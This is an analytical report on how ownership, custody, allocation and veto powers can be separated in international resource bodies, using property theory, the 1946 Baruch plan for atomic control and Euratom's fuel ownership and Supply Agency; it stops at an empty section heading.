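# Title, custody, allocation and veto as separate powers of international resource bodies

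## The four powers and how they come apart

An international resource body is an organisation that several states set up, usually by treaty, to govern a material that all of them want or fear. Governments have created such bodies for nuclear fuel, deep seabed minerals and commodities such as coffee and tin. Recent proposals would create one for frontier compute, the large clusters of specialised chips that train and run the most capable AI systems. The founders have to settle whether the body may own the resource (title), hold it physically (custody), decide who uses it (allocation) or block its use (veto). People tend to call all of these powers "control", but a body can have any one of them without the others.

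A resource body can fail through abuse or paralysis. Abuse means that the holder of a power uses it outside its mandate, or in ways that those harmed cannot check. Paralysis means that the body fails to make the decisions it exists to make.

Four different parties can hold the four powers over the same grain. Suppose that after a bad harvest a farmers' cooperative owns 1,000 tonnes of wheat. The wheat sits in a silo that a storage company runs. A town committee rations it, allowing each household a set number of kilos at a fixed price. A food inspector can embargo the whole stock.

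The cooperative has **title**, which means it legally owns the resource, even if someone else holds it. The storage company has **custody**, which means it physically holds the resource or runs the place where it is kept. The committee has **allocation authority**, the right to decide who may use how much, and on what terms. The inspector has a **veto**, the power to stop a use or a decision.

The cooperative has title to the wheat and could sell all of it without affecting any household's ration, as long as the new owner has to respect the ration. The storage company has custody, so it may not lawfully give any wheat away, but it is the only one of the four that can open the silo immediately. The committee allocates the wheat among households but owns none of it. The inspector has a veto and can block wheat from reaching the whole town, but cannot release any. If the committee takes over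 the silo, it no longer needs to send the storage company a written order, and outsiders lose an easy way to check that the wheat went where it should.

### Where the idea of separable rights comes from

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (Hohfeld, 1913) distinguishes four legal positions, each with a counterpart in another person. If I have a right, you have a duty. If I have a privilege, I do no wrong by acting, and you have no right that I refrain. If I have a power, I can choose to change your legal position, and you are under a liability to have it changed. If I have an immunity, you cannot change my legal position.

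The difference between a right and a privilege matters to anyone with a ration card. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, without promising to let go of the dish. They have given him a privilege, so he wrongs nobody by eating, but they may still hold on to the dish. A ration card that grants only a privilege is of little use if the storage company keeps its doors shut. The household needs a right, which means that somebody has a duty to hand over the wheat.

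Most of what a resource body does falls under Hohfeld's idea of a power. One person can have a power over another's title, as when a sheriff with a court's writ sells a debtor's land without owning it. Hohfeld also separated having a power from being free to use it. A landowner who has promised a neighbour not to sell to a certain buyer still has the power to do so, but breaks a duty to the neighbour by using it. An official can abuse a power in much the same way by signing a release that binds everyone, for a reason the official was not entitled to act on.

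Tony Honoré, an Oxford legal scholar, broke ownership into parts in a 1961 essay, "Ownership", by asking what a full owner normally has. Cole and Ostrom (2012), in *Property in Land and Other Resources*, count nine rights and two duties in his list. The owner may possess the thing exclusively, use it, manage it, take its income and dispose of its capital. The owner is also secure against losing it, can pass it on, holds it with no end date, and has a residual claim to get it back when lesser interests in it end. In return, the owner must not use it harmfully and can lose it to creditors. A tenant has many of these rights and duties, but lacks the right to the capital, the open-ended term and the residual claim.

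Honoré's list suits land. Fisheries, forests and groundwater are harder to fence, and for these Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, drew up a shorter one:

- *Access*: the right to enter the resource.
- *Withdrawal*: the right to take its products, such as fish or water.
- *Management*: the right to regulate how people use it and to improve it.
- *Exclusion*: the right to decide who gets access, and how they may pass that access on.
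- *Alienation*: the right to sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion.

Schlager and Ostrom's main distinction is between using a resource and making the rules for its use. Holders of Alaskan salmon and herring permits can sell those permits freely, as owners could, but Schlager and Ostrom class them as mere "authorized users" because a state commission fixes the number of permits and the fishers have no say in the rules.

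Scholars disagree about which of these rights makes somebody an owner. Legal writers have often treated the right to exclude as the essence of property, while resource economists have often equated ownership with the right to sell, as Cole and Ostrom observe. A reader can therefore tell very little from a treaty clause that gives a resource body "ownership" without checking which of these rights come with it.

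### Mapping the older categories onto the four powers

| Power | Hohfeld | Honoré | Schlager and Ostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | A bundle of rights, privileges, powers and immunities | Capital, power to pass on, no end date, residual claim | Alienation, roughly |
| Custody | No single category; possession is a set of facts | Exclusive possession, roughly | No equivalent |
| Allocation authority | A power to give others privileges and rights of use | Management | Management and exclusion together |
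| Veto | A power to impose a duty to refrain, or a limit on someone else's power | No equivalent | Part of exclusion |

Of the four powers, custody fits least well into the frameworks of Hohfeld and of Schlager and Ostrom. Hohfeld separated legal relations from the physical facts that give rise to them, and counted possession among the facts. A man who says he has "transferred" his watch may mean that he handed it over, or that he passed on the legal interest and kept the watch. Schlager and Ostrom have no category for custody, since a fishery can't be put in storage. Plutonium and wheat can, so a custodian with no right to use the stock may still be able to use it, and even an owner with a perfect claim may be unable to get at it.

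In this report, title means legal ownership alone, and any say over use is counted separately. This is narrower than Honoré's full ownership, in which the owner also uses and manages the thing. Title is also not a single right in Hohfeld's terms. A later article, *'Standard Jural Relations of Ownership'*, combines Honoré's and Hohfeld's schemes and treats the "bundle of rights" as containing privileges, powers and immunities as well as rights.

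No earlier concept matches the veto exactly. Exclusion, as Schlager and Ostrom define it, includes letting people in as well as keeping them out, whereas the grain inspector can only refuse. An embargo order puts a new duty on people who were free to take wheat the day before. If the committee instead needs the inspector's signature, it has no power to release anything alone. The household gets no bread either way, but when a signature is required, the inspector can stop the release by doing nothing.

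Sikor, He and Lestrelin (2017), in *Property Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, expanded Schlager and Ostrom's scheme to eight rights and used "allocation" differently from this report, to mean the right to assign decision-making rights to particular actors. That right is one level above allocation authority as defined here. For example, it would cover appointing the committee that sets rations, rather than setting them. They also added a right of monitoring, which none of the four powers covers. An inspectorate that may only observe and report cannot release or stop anything, though its reports may determine how another body uses a veto.

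### Powers of the body and powers inside it

A veto can belong to a body, for use against outsiders, or to a single member, for use inside the body. "The committee has a veto over exports" could therefore mean that the committee as a whole can forbid a merchant to ship wheat abroad, or that any one member can stop the committee from approving a shipment. It matters which is meant, because the first power makes the committee strong, while the second may leave it unable to act.

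Property theory already contains the distinction. In Cole and Ostrom's standard account of common property, each member of the owning group has a right to exclude non-members but not fellow members. Schlager and Ostrom add three levels of decision. Catching fish is an operational act, changing the rules about nets is a collective choice, and deciding who may take part in changing those rules is a constitutional choice. A committee member's vote on the ration is a collective choice. The founding agreement that grants the vote belongs to the higher, constitutional level, and whoever can amend that agreement can remove the vote.

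The powers a body holds and the rule it follows in using them can vary independently. Founders can give a body title, custody and allocation authority over all the grain in a country but require unanimity for every decision, so that any one member can block the release of grain. They can also give a body a single narrow power and let its chair use it alone.

### What changes the worth of a power: exclusivity and discretion

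Exclusivity is a rule that nobody outside the body may lawfully hold or produce the resource. Under this rule, a household that the ration committee turns down cannot lawfully get wheat anywhere else, whereas without it the household could buy wheat in the next valley.

The best field evidence in this literature concerns a narrower power, the ability to keep outsiders off one fishing ground. At Valença in Brazil, fishers divided an estuary among different kinds of gear and drew lots for the good spots. The arrangement worked for decades because nobody else wanted to fish there. Then the government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The local fishers did not qualify, but wealthier people nearby did, and they hired crews to fish the estuary. Schlager and Ostrom recount how the newcomers and the local fishers fought, with shootings and wrecked equipment, until overfishing emptied the estuary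 and everyone left. The local fishers' authority over how to fish was real, but it became useless once they could not decide who fished.

Maine's lobster fishery is the reverse case. Researchers compared three lobster grounds whose harbour gangs defended their boundaries, by cutting intruders' traps loose, with three adjoining grounds whose boundaries had become porous. Schlager and Ostrom report that lobstermen on the defended grounds caught 60 per cent more lobsters per trap and earned an average of $22,929 a year, against $16,449 on the other grounds. The income figures come from only 27 men, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. After 1920, motorboats could reach grounds that had been too far or too rough, and in southern Maine it became harder to drive them off until the gangs largely gave up. Exclusivity can erode in the same way, even if the rule formally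 remains, when technology makes a resource easier to reach or produce.

Discretion is how far the holder of a power may choose rather than apply criteria fixed in advance. Hohfeld's innkeeper has very little. A traveller who applies properly and offers payment puts the innkeeper under a duty to provide a room, so the traveller holds the power even though the innkeeper runs the inn. A resource body that must release fuel or grain to any applicant who meets published conditions is in much the same position as the innkeeper.

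Much depends on who judges whether the applicant has met the criteria. Even a numerical criterion limits discretion only if someone other than the decision-maker can check the measurement. China's Sloping Land Conversion Program pays farmers to plant trees on steep fields, which the national rule defines as those with a slope of more than 25 degrees. In the village they studied, Sikor and colleagues found that this criterion left local officials plenty of room for interpretation, and that the officials drew the eligible zones without consulting the villagers.

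Exclusivity and wide discretion each make the other worse for applicants. An applicant facing a capricious committee can go to another supplier if there is one, and an applicant facing a monopoly can appeal to any fixed criteria. If a body has both exclusivity and wide discretion, the applicant can do neither.

### Winning and blocking coalitions

A winning coalition is a group that can pass a decision, or bring about a use of the resource, without anyone else's agreement. A blocking coalition is a group that can prevent either. If a committee has *n* members with one vote each and a release needs *q* votes, the smallest winning coalition has *q* members. The smallest blocking coalition has *n* − *q* + 1 members, which leaves the others one vote short. For the ration committee in this example, *n* is five.

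| Rule for releasing wheat | Fewest members who can cause a release | Fewest who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four votes of five | 4 | 2 |
| All five votes | 5 | 1 |
| Three votes, including the chair's | 3 | 1, the chair |
| Release goes ahead unless four vote to refuse | 2 | 4 |

The last row differs from the second in its default rule, which determines what happens to a request if the body fails to decide. The threshold is still four votes, but a request is now approved unless four members vote to refuse it, so two members who decline to refuse are enough to release the wheat. Anyone who reads only the voting threshold in a founding treaty can therefore get the balance of power backwards.

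The sociologist James Coleman drew the underlying distinction between the power to initiate action and the power to prevent it in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He also considered the body's own power to act. By his analysis, the voting rules of the United Nations Security Council left it with nearly no power to act from the start, and enlargement reduced that power further. Coleman warned that such results describe what the rules make possible and do not by themselves predict behaviour. Members may trade favours or fear being blamed for a refusal.

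Each case raises the questions of how small a group can cause a use of the resource and how small a group can prevent one. The answers have to count everyone whose cooperation the use requires, inside or outside the body. Under simple majority, a lawful release of the town's wheat requires three committee members, a storage company that opens the doors and an inspector who does not object. Either the company or the inspector can stop the release alone, although the company would break its duty by doing so. The cooperative holds title but counts only if the others need its consent, so its title may give it no power over the release or as much as a veto. The storage company can carry out an unlawful release by itself.

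## The 1946 plan to give one atomic authority every power

In 1946 the United States proposed an international body with all four powers over the materials for atomic bombs. It would own the uranium, run the mines and the dangerous plants, decide who got fuel, and license the reactors it did not run. Governments argued about the plan at the United Nations for more than three years and never set the body up, so nobody can say whether it would have abused its powers. The debate did leave a detailed record of why governments objected to giving one body so many powers.

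A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power agency, drew up the plan. The board advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, released in March 1946, called the new body the Atomic Development Authority.

### What the authority would own, run, lease and license

Bombs and reactors both start from uranium, and the consultants wanted the plan to cover thorium too. Large reactors and separation plants produce special fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium), which can fuel a reactor or, in some forms, a bomb.

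The authority would own every useful deposit of uranium or thorium, or control it through a lease, and it alone would mine the ore. It would own and run the refineries, keep the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium. It would also own and run the plants that make special fissile material, including Hanford and Oak Ridge, the American sites that had supplied the wartime bombs.

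The authority would hold both title and custody until fuel left for a national reactor. It would then lease the fuel, giving up custody but keeping title. The consultants expected title to let the authority set the conditions of use. The cooperative in the grain example had no such power over the rations, although it owned the wheat. The lease would also give the authority's staff a reason to visit the reactor.

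The authority would supply fuel only in "denatured" form, contaminated so that it would not readily make a bomb. The consultants thought that reversing the process would be difficult and easy to detect. But Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, warned in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that the public had overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, noted that the principle had still not been demonstrated in practice. Without effective denaturing, a state with leased fuel had custody of bomb material, and the authority's title would have given little protection in a crisis.

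Licensing would give the authority a veto over outsiders. A government that wanted a research reactor would submit the design and, if it was approved, receive a licence and a lease of fuel together. Power reactors would face stricter conditions. For example, they were to have no place to insert uranium or thorium, which a reactor can turn into new bomb material. The authority would deal with governments and leave them to deal with their own companies and laboratories.

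| Resource or plant | Title | Custody | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and thorium deposits | Authority, or a lease to it | Authority | Authority |
| Refined metal and stockpiles | Authority | Authority | Authority |
| Plants making special fissile material | Authority | Authority, on a host's territory | Authority, with locations set by its charter |
| Denatured fuel on lease | Authority | The state that leases it | Authority, through the lease |
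| Research and power reactors using that fuel | National or private owner | National or private operator | The operator, within the licence |

The consultants wanted to centralise only the stages that could lead to a bomb. They asked for a deliberate effort to leave safe work, including most research, in national and private hands, and they hoped this would keep the burden of security tolerable.

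### Why an outsider's mine would be a warning

The consultants rejected the alternative of letting countries run their own atomic industries under inspection, because the same ore and the same reactor can be used to produce power or bombs. An inspector at a lawful national mine would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the uranium.

Giving the authority the sole right to mine uranium removes that problem, because anyone else's mine is then a violation from the day it opens, whatever its owner says it is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called such a mine a "red light" and applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium. It admitted that a government might hide a single operation by camouflage or in a remote place, but judged that the whole effort from mine to bomb would be too large to conceal.

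The 1946 plan also had a practical reason for having the authority operate atomic facilities as well as police them. An agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology, and good scientists would not want to work for it. The authority would therefore do its own research, even on atomic explosives, so that it could recognise new dangers before anyone else exploited them.

This is a good argument for exclusivity and custody, but a much weaker one for title. A mine opened by an outsider would be just as clear a signal if India or Canada still owned the ore in the ground, as long as only the authority could lawfully dig it up. The consultants partly conceded this by accepting leases.

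Exclusivity also relied on the consultants' belief that rich ores lay in few enough places to make policing manageable. Wu points out that after the negotiations, prospectors found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946.

### Strategic balance

The authority's plants would have to stand in countries with their own armies, and the consultants did not believe the authority could defend them. They wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be little more than a token. A host government could therefore seize the plants regardless of the rules, just as the storage company in the grain example could open the silo.

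Their safeguard was **strategic balance**, which meant distributing plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil. If one country seized its plants, others would have similar ones within their borders. The authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war.

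While drafting the 1946 plan, one of its drafters imagined how a seizure would unfold in a fictional country called Ruritania. The ruler sends soldiers to remove the authority's staff and seize an atomic plant. Other countries ask what has happened to their inspectors and get no satisfactory answer. They go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft target the plant first.

Strategic balance was meant to make seizing a plant unrewarding, but it would not prevent a seizure, and it would work only if the other governments reacted in time. A country with no plant on its territory would have nothing to take over in response and would depend on the countries that had one.

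Spreading the authority's plants across several countries reassured countries that feared the United States, but it also shortened the route to a bomb for every host. Baruch thought that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, while a host that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

### What the consultants left open on allocation

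The consultants were definite about title and custody but mostly listed questions about allocation. They asked which mines the authority should work if the world did not need the output of every mine, how it should share fuel among countries and at what price, and how it could take back an activity that it had once classed as safe. They called these questions difficult and expected negotiators to answer them.

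The plan went furthest on electricity. Plants making special fissile material would produce large amounts of power as a by-product. Strategic balance would decide which countries got these plants, regardless of their need for power. The host country could choose the site within its borders. The authority would hand over the electricity at the plant, and the host would distribute it.

The consultants suggested competitive bids for the safer power plants, which would run on denatured fuel. Suppose coal power costs one country 2 cents a unit and another 5 cents. The first has no reason to bid more than 2 cents for atomic power, while the second can bid almost 5. The plant would go to the country where coal power is more expensive, and the world would save more of its coal and oil.

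Bidding would have reduced the authority's discretion, because a price is easier to check than an official's judgement of need. But the authority would still have decided how much fuel to offer, and exclusivity would have made it the only lawful seller. Bids also depend on what a country can pay, so a poor country with no coal might need the plant most and still be outbid.

The consultants left the political arrangements just as open. Some organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the authority much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. Some decisions would need the approval of individual nations, others would need only that of the United Nations organ, and the authority could make the rest alone. The consultants did not say which decisions belonged in which group, and the negotiators soon had to decide this.

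### Baruch's demand on the veto

Before Baruch spoke, his delegation had weakened the authority's title. Mining executives lobbied him against international ownership. One of his advisers, a mining engineer, doubted that anybody could manage all the world's sources, and another thought the idea violated the rights of private enterprise. Baruch settled on the word "dominion" for the authority's relation to raw materials and let the exact form of control vary by deposit. A later American memorandum, which Wu describes, gave the authority ownership of all uranium and thorium once produced, but left mining in national hands, subject to the authority's controls.

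Baruch was much less flexible about punishment. He told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He meant the veto in the Security Council, which let each of the five permanent members block penalties against itself or an ally. He argued that there would be no time for long debate, since a bomb could follow a seizure in perhaps a year.

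The Security Council had eleven members at the time, and a decision on sanctions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Any permanent member could therefore block sanctions alone. Without the veto, blocking them would have taken five members. When the Council discussed the plan in June 1948, the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine held two seats, so they would have needed three other members to withhold their votes.

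Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had opposed adding sanctions. They saw the authority as a warning device and assumed that war would probably follow a serious violation, whatever the treaty's terms. On that view, the veto mattered less than Baruch supposed, because a permanent member could use it to block a lawful penalty but not to stop other countries from deciding to fight.

Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up, for atomic energy, a protection that the United States also valued. When governments drafted the UN Charter, the American administration had insisted on a veto because it would not let anyone order American forces into action without its consent. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that all the great powers would still vigorously oppose losing the veto over the use of armed force.

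### What the Commission's reports changed

The UN Atomic Energy Commission sent its First Report to the Security Council on 31 December 1946. The report went further than Baruch's speech, which had concentrated on punishment. It declared that the permanent members' rule of unanimity "shall have no relation to the work of the international control agency". No government could use a veto to stop the agency from carrying out its treaty duties or to obstruct inspection. Nor could a wilful violator use a veto to escape the penalties the treaty set for the crimes it defined.

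The First Report no longer required international title to mines or to ore still in the ground. The Commission wanted safeguards to begin when miners extracted the ore, and it listed inspection, management and licensing among the possible methods. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the American bomb programme, recounts that the Soviet Union abstained in the vote.

The Second Report followed on 11 September 1947 (UN Atomic Energy Commission, *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission*, 1949). In it, the majority tried to keep the agency strong while reducing its discretion, and divided the powers as follows.

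- *Ownership.* The agency would own source material, nuclear fuel and dangerous plants as a trustee for all the signatory states together. The treaty would closely control its right to dispose of them.
- *Management.* The agency would run the dangerous plants, but would have to agree with each host on matters such as where a plant stood and what compensation it paid for materials.
- *Licensing.* Countries could run safer facilities under the agency's licence and inspection, using denatured fuel if denaturing turned out to work.
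- *Quotas.* The American proposals of 1946 had included quotas for the sale or lease of materials. For plants and weapons-usable stocks, the Second Report left the principles of distribution to the treaty, so that no location would have a larger share than others. The majority thought these shares too important to world security for the agency to set.

The plan also limited inspectors' powers, requiring special consent or a warrant from a domestic or international court for some searches. Military reservations would not be exempt from inspection.

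In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the majority had moved the hardest allocation decisions from collective choice to constitutional choice. The treaty would fix the principles in advance, so the agency's officials could not favour a friendly country with an extra plant. This also made the plan less flexible, because governments might have had to renegotiate the treaty if demand for power shifted or new ore was found in an inconvenient place.

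### The Soviet and Indian objections

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer at length in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that the plan would create "a sort of international trust" under American control, in which American financial and industrial monopolies would command as they saw fit. By "trust" he meant a cartel. The majority had already used the word in nearly the opposite sense in the Second Report, with a trustee in mind who holds property for the benefit of others.

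He was more precise about voting, arguing that a simple majority would decide on sanctions and that the United States would dictate to the majority. Andrei Vyshinsky, who spoke for the Soviet Union when the General Assembly took up the plan later in 1948, also described an American-dominated trust that relied on a voting majority the United States could always count on. He said that the agency could easily hold back the development of many countries and that its inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of Soviet military targets.

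The voting record partly supports the Soviet delegates. *Seven States Agree on Plan*, a newspaper report from August 1947, lists seven governments that backed the detailed proposals: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, China and Brazil. When the Commission adopted the Second Report two weeks later, only the Soviet Union voted against it and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1947). A Soviet government could reasonably expect to lose most votes in the new agency. Treaty limits on the agency's discretion would give little reassurance to a country that expected its opponents to interpret them. The votes do not prove, however, that the other members would have voted for abuse, or that American financiers would have run the agency.

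Gromyko rejected agency ownership, management and licensing. His government proposed national ownership with periodic international inspections, plus special investigations when there was reason to suspect a violation. The Americans dismissed this as mostly bookkeeping and reports. Vyshinsky also offered a quota system that would share out raw materials and atomic fuel among countries. The quotas would have put allocation under an agreed rule without giving title to an international body. They would also have left fuel in national hands, where Lilienthal's board thought inspectors could not tell peaceful from military purposes.

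India had a narrower objection, and its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, wanted the Assembly to approve the majority plan in substance but not in every detail. India could not accept international ownership of the raw materials of atomic energy while other materials, such as oil, remained privately owned, with no international control. She thought full and free inspection and control of production would be safe enough without international ownership.

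General Andrew McNaughton of Canada and Hector McNeil of Britain replied to the critics of ownership that the plan did require countries to give up some sovereign rights, but so did all international collaboration. If governments were going to balk at that, McNeil said, "we might as well shut up shop". They added that countries like Canada and the United States would contribute the most, and that only international development would bring the full benefits.

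This was a fair answer to a general complaint about sovereignty, but it did not explain why uranium needed an international owner and oil did not. The best reply was that uranium can be made into a bomb, but that danger justifies exclusivity and control of production, which Pandit was largely prepared to accept. The majority had already dropped compulsory ownership of ore in the ground, and never showed convincingly what title to mined ore would add if the agency controlled every later step.

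### How much the distribution of powers explains

If the majority had given up international title altogether, it would have met India's main objection but not satisfied the Soviet Union. The Soviets also refused agency management and licensing, and opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country. In July 1946 Gromyko called the proposed inspection irreconcilable with state sovereignty. Later Soviet proposals accepted more inspection, but far less than the majority thought necessary.

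There was perhaps more room for compromise on voting. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control organs should decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Wu, drawing on the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, suggests that the Americans missed a chance to find out which cases it meant. A deal might have allowed majority votes on daily operations and kept the great-power veto on punishment. The American insistence on sanctions without a veto gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse that had little to do with the control of uranium.

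Even a deal on voting would not have settled who disarmed first. The Soviet draft treaty required countries to destroy their atomic weapons within three months of it taking effect. The United States would give up its bombs only when international safeguards were working, and would not say exactly when. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. That month the United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini.

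The head start also meant that there would have been no strategic balance during the transition, because all the existing plants were American. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This was meant to reassure Americans, some of whom worried about the large Soviet army while their own was shrinking fast. To a Soviet reader, it meant having to trust the only country that had the bomb for several years. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it exploded in 1949.

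Soviet archives make it doubtful that any redesign would have worked. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, concludes that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. Wu, writing before historians had such documents, was more cautious about Soviet motives and more critical of the Americans for giving very little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept.

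Distrust and the American head start were probably enough to defeat the plan by themselves. Concentrating powers in one agency made agreement harder, because a government that expects to be outvoted has more to fear from an agency that owns, operates and licenses than from one that only inspects. The Soviet objections do not show how much harder, since they mix dislike of the agency's powers with fear of the country likely to lead it. India's position is better evidence, because India supported most of the plan and accepted intrusive inspection and control of production, but still refused to hand over title.

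## Legal title in Euratom's ownership of nuclear fuel

In 1957 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, and giving it title to nuclear fuel. Nine years earlier, India had refused to agree to an international body holding such title. Euratom remains legally separate from the European Union but has the same members and institutions. It owns nearly all the civil special fissile material in its member states, but the companies that hold the fuel decide how to use it. Most of the disputes that reached the courts concerned another power, the right of Euratom's Supply Agency to conclude or refuse contracts for nuclear material.

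The negotiators cared a great deal about ownership. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, said that whoever owned the fuel would be in a position to make nuclear weapons, and parts of the French government feared that West Germany would make them. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) recounts that the West Germans wanted Euratom to have "custody" of fissile material, and opposed both ownership and a purchase monopoly. In November 1956 they accepted the monopoly on condition that governments would review it after a set period, and that countries could buy for themselves if Euratom's policies were abusive or supplies ran very short. Britain stayed out, partly to avoid relying on raw materials it did not control.

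### What the Community owns and what the holder keeps

Articles 86 to 91 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) set out the ownership rules. Under Article 86, special fissile material becomes the property of "the Community", meaning Euratom, when anyone in a member state produces or imports it. The article covers only material under Euratom's safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that excludes material for defence. Natural uranium is not special fissile material, so national law determines who owns it.

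Article 87 gives a holder who has properly acquired the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the safeguards, the health and safety rules and the Supply Agency's option to buy. A utility does not need the owner's permission to load a reactor and pays no rent, whereas under the 1946 plan a lease would have set the terms of use.

Suppose a Belgian utility buys enriched uranium worth €10 million from an American supplier, and a Swedish factory makes it into fuel rods.

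| Stage | Title | Custody | Right to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States, before delivery | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier |
| On arrival in Belgium | Community | Utility | Utility |
| At the Swedish factory | Community | Factory | Utility |
| In the reactor | Community | Utility | Utility |
| Spent fuel, with the plutonium formed in it | Community | Utility | Utility, subject to the Agency's option |

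The Treaty requires the Agency to record the Community's ownership in a special account. If a utility's uranium is worth €10 million, the account credits the utility with that amount because the uranium has become Community property, and debits it the same amount because the uranium stays in its possession. The entries cancel out, so no payment is needed. If the price falls by a fifth before the utility uses the fuel, the utility bears the €2 million loss under Article 89, just as it would keep any gain.

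In Honoré's terms, the utility has the use, the management and the income, while the Community has a title that brings it neither income nor risk of loss. The rules for the Agency's purchases reflect this. When the Agency exercises its option on natural uranium, it acquires ownership. With enriched uranium or plutonium, which the Community already owns, it acquires only the right to use and consume the material, and it would have to pay for that right even though it is part of Euratom.

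According to Ozga, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can penalize a company that breaks the rules by withdrawing source materials such as natural uranium, as well as fissile materials. The Community does not own natural uranium, so the power to withdraw it cannot depend on title.

Ownership can matter when a company goes bankrupt. The failure of Nuexco, a US-Swiss company involved in leasing Brazilian uranium, led to a dispute over enriched uranium that had been stored in Germany, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Article 75 of the Euratom Treaty exempts material from Community ownership if a foreign company sends it to Europe for processing and then takes it back. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that enrichment counts as "processing", as Times Higher Education reported in *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), so a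 European plant can enrich a foreign customer's uranium and return it without the Community ever owning it.

### The Supply Agency's powers on paper

The Treaty deals with supply in a separate chapter, Articles 52 to 76 of the European Union's consolidated text. Producers in the member states must offer their ores, natural uranium and fissile material to the Supply Agency, which has an option to buy them. The Agency also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community.

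These articles gave the Agency allocation authority and exclusivity, but little discretion. Under Article 60, users tell the Agency what they need, producers tell it what they can offer, and the Agency matches orders to supplies. If supplies fall short, it divides them in proportion to the orders. For example, if 600 tonnes were on offer and three buyers ordered 450, 300 and 150 tonnes, they would get 300, 200 and 100. Article 61 obliges the Agency to fill every order unless "legal or material obstacles" prevent it, and Article 52 forbids it from securing a privileged position for certain users.

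The conditions that West Germany obtained in 1956 have close counterparts in the Treaty. Article 66 lets users buy directly from abroad for a year if the Commission finds that the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices. Article 76 provided for governments to reconsider the whole supply chapter after seven years.

The Agency is subordinate to the Commission, which appoints its director general, issues directives to it and can veto its decisions. A company that objects to a decision can refer it to the Commission, which must rule within a month, and the company can then go to court.

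### From allocating fuel to co-signing contracts

The Agency began operating in June 1960 and almost immediately set aside the matching procedure for natural uranium. Supplies were plentiful, so its first rules let users choose a supplier, negotiate a contract and submit it to the Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the contract counted as concluded.

Today the buyer and seller sign first and submit the contract to the Euratom Supply Agency within ten working days. The Agency then has ten working days to sign or refuse, unless it needs more information, according to its *Contract management*. It can attach conditions, but it must give reasons for a condition or a refusal. The procedure also covers enriched uranium and plutonium.

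In effect, the Agency gave up most of its allocation authority and kept a veto over outsiders. The utility chooses the supplier, quantity and price, but the Agency must sign the contract along with the two companies. Under the 1960 rules, the Agency's silence counted as approval of a contract for natural uranium, whereas a contract is now incomplete until the Agency signs it. The Agency also gained discretion, because deciding whether a contract fits the "common supply policy" takes judgement, while anyone can check the arithmetic of proportional shares.

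### Commission v France

Article 76 allowed the Council, where member governments vote, to confirm or replace the supply chapter after seven years. By the end of 1964 the Council had done neither, and France treated the chapter as lapsed. The French Atomic Energy Commission, a state body, bypassed the Supply Agency to buy enriched uranium from West Germany and plutonium from Canada and Italy, and to sell about two tonnes of enriched uranium to an Italian agency. The European Commission found out about the deals mainly through inquiries in 1968, and took France to court in 1971.

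France argued that its partners had only applied the chapter in a "purely formal" way. The drafters had expected a shortage, but there was now a surplus of natural uranium, and the United States had a near monopoly on enriched uranium. The Commission replied that Europe needed a common buyer because there were so few sellers.

In its *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971), the European Court of Justice agreed with France that the Agency's work had not produced a market price for fissile material, but ruled that France had broken the Treaty. It held that the states could not take back a power they had transferred to the Community unless the Treaty expressly allowed it, and that the supply rules remained binding even when the market made them less necessary.

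New supply rules required unanimity in the Council, so any one of the six governments could block them. On France's reading, the Agency's powers would have ended if the Council stayed deadlocked. The Court decided that the old rules continued until the Council replaced them, so a deadlock would leave the Agency's powers in place.

Title played almost no part in the case. The Community owned the enriched uranium both before and after France sold it to Italy, so the sale transferred only custody and the right of use. Every article the Court named in its finding against France came from the supply chapter. The exclusive contracting right had not been very effective either. France had disregarded it for years, and the only consequences were a declaration that France had broken the Treaty and an order to pay costs.

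### The Portuguese uranium nobody wanted

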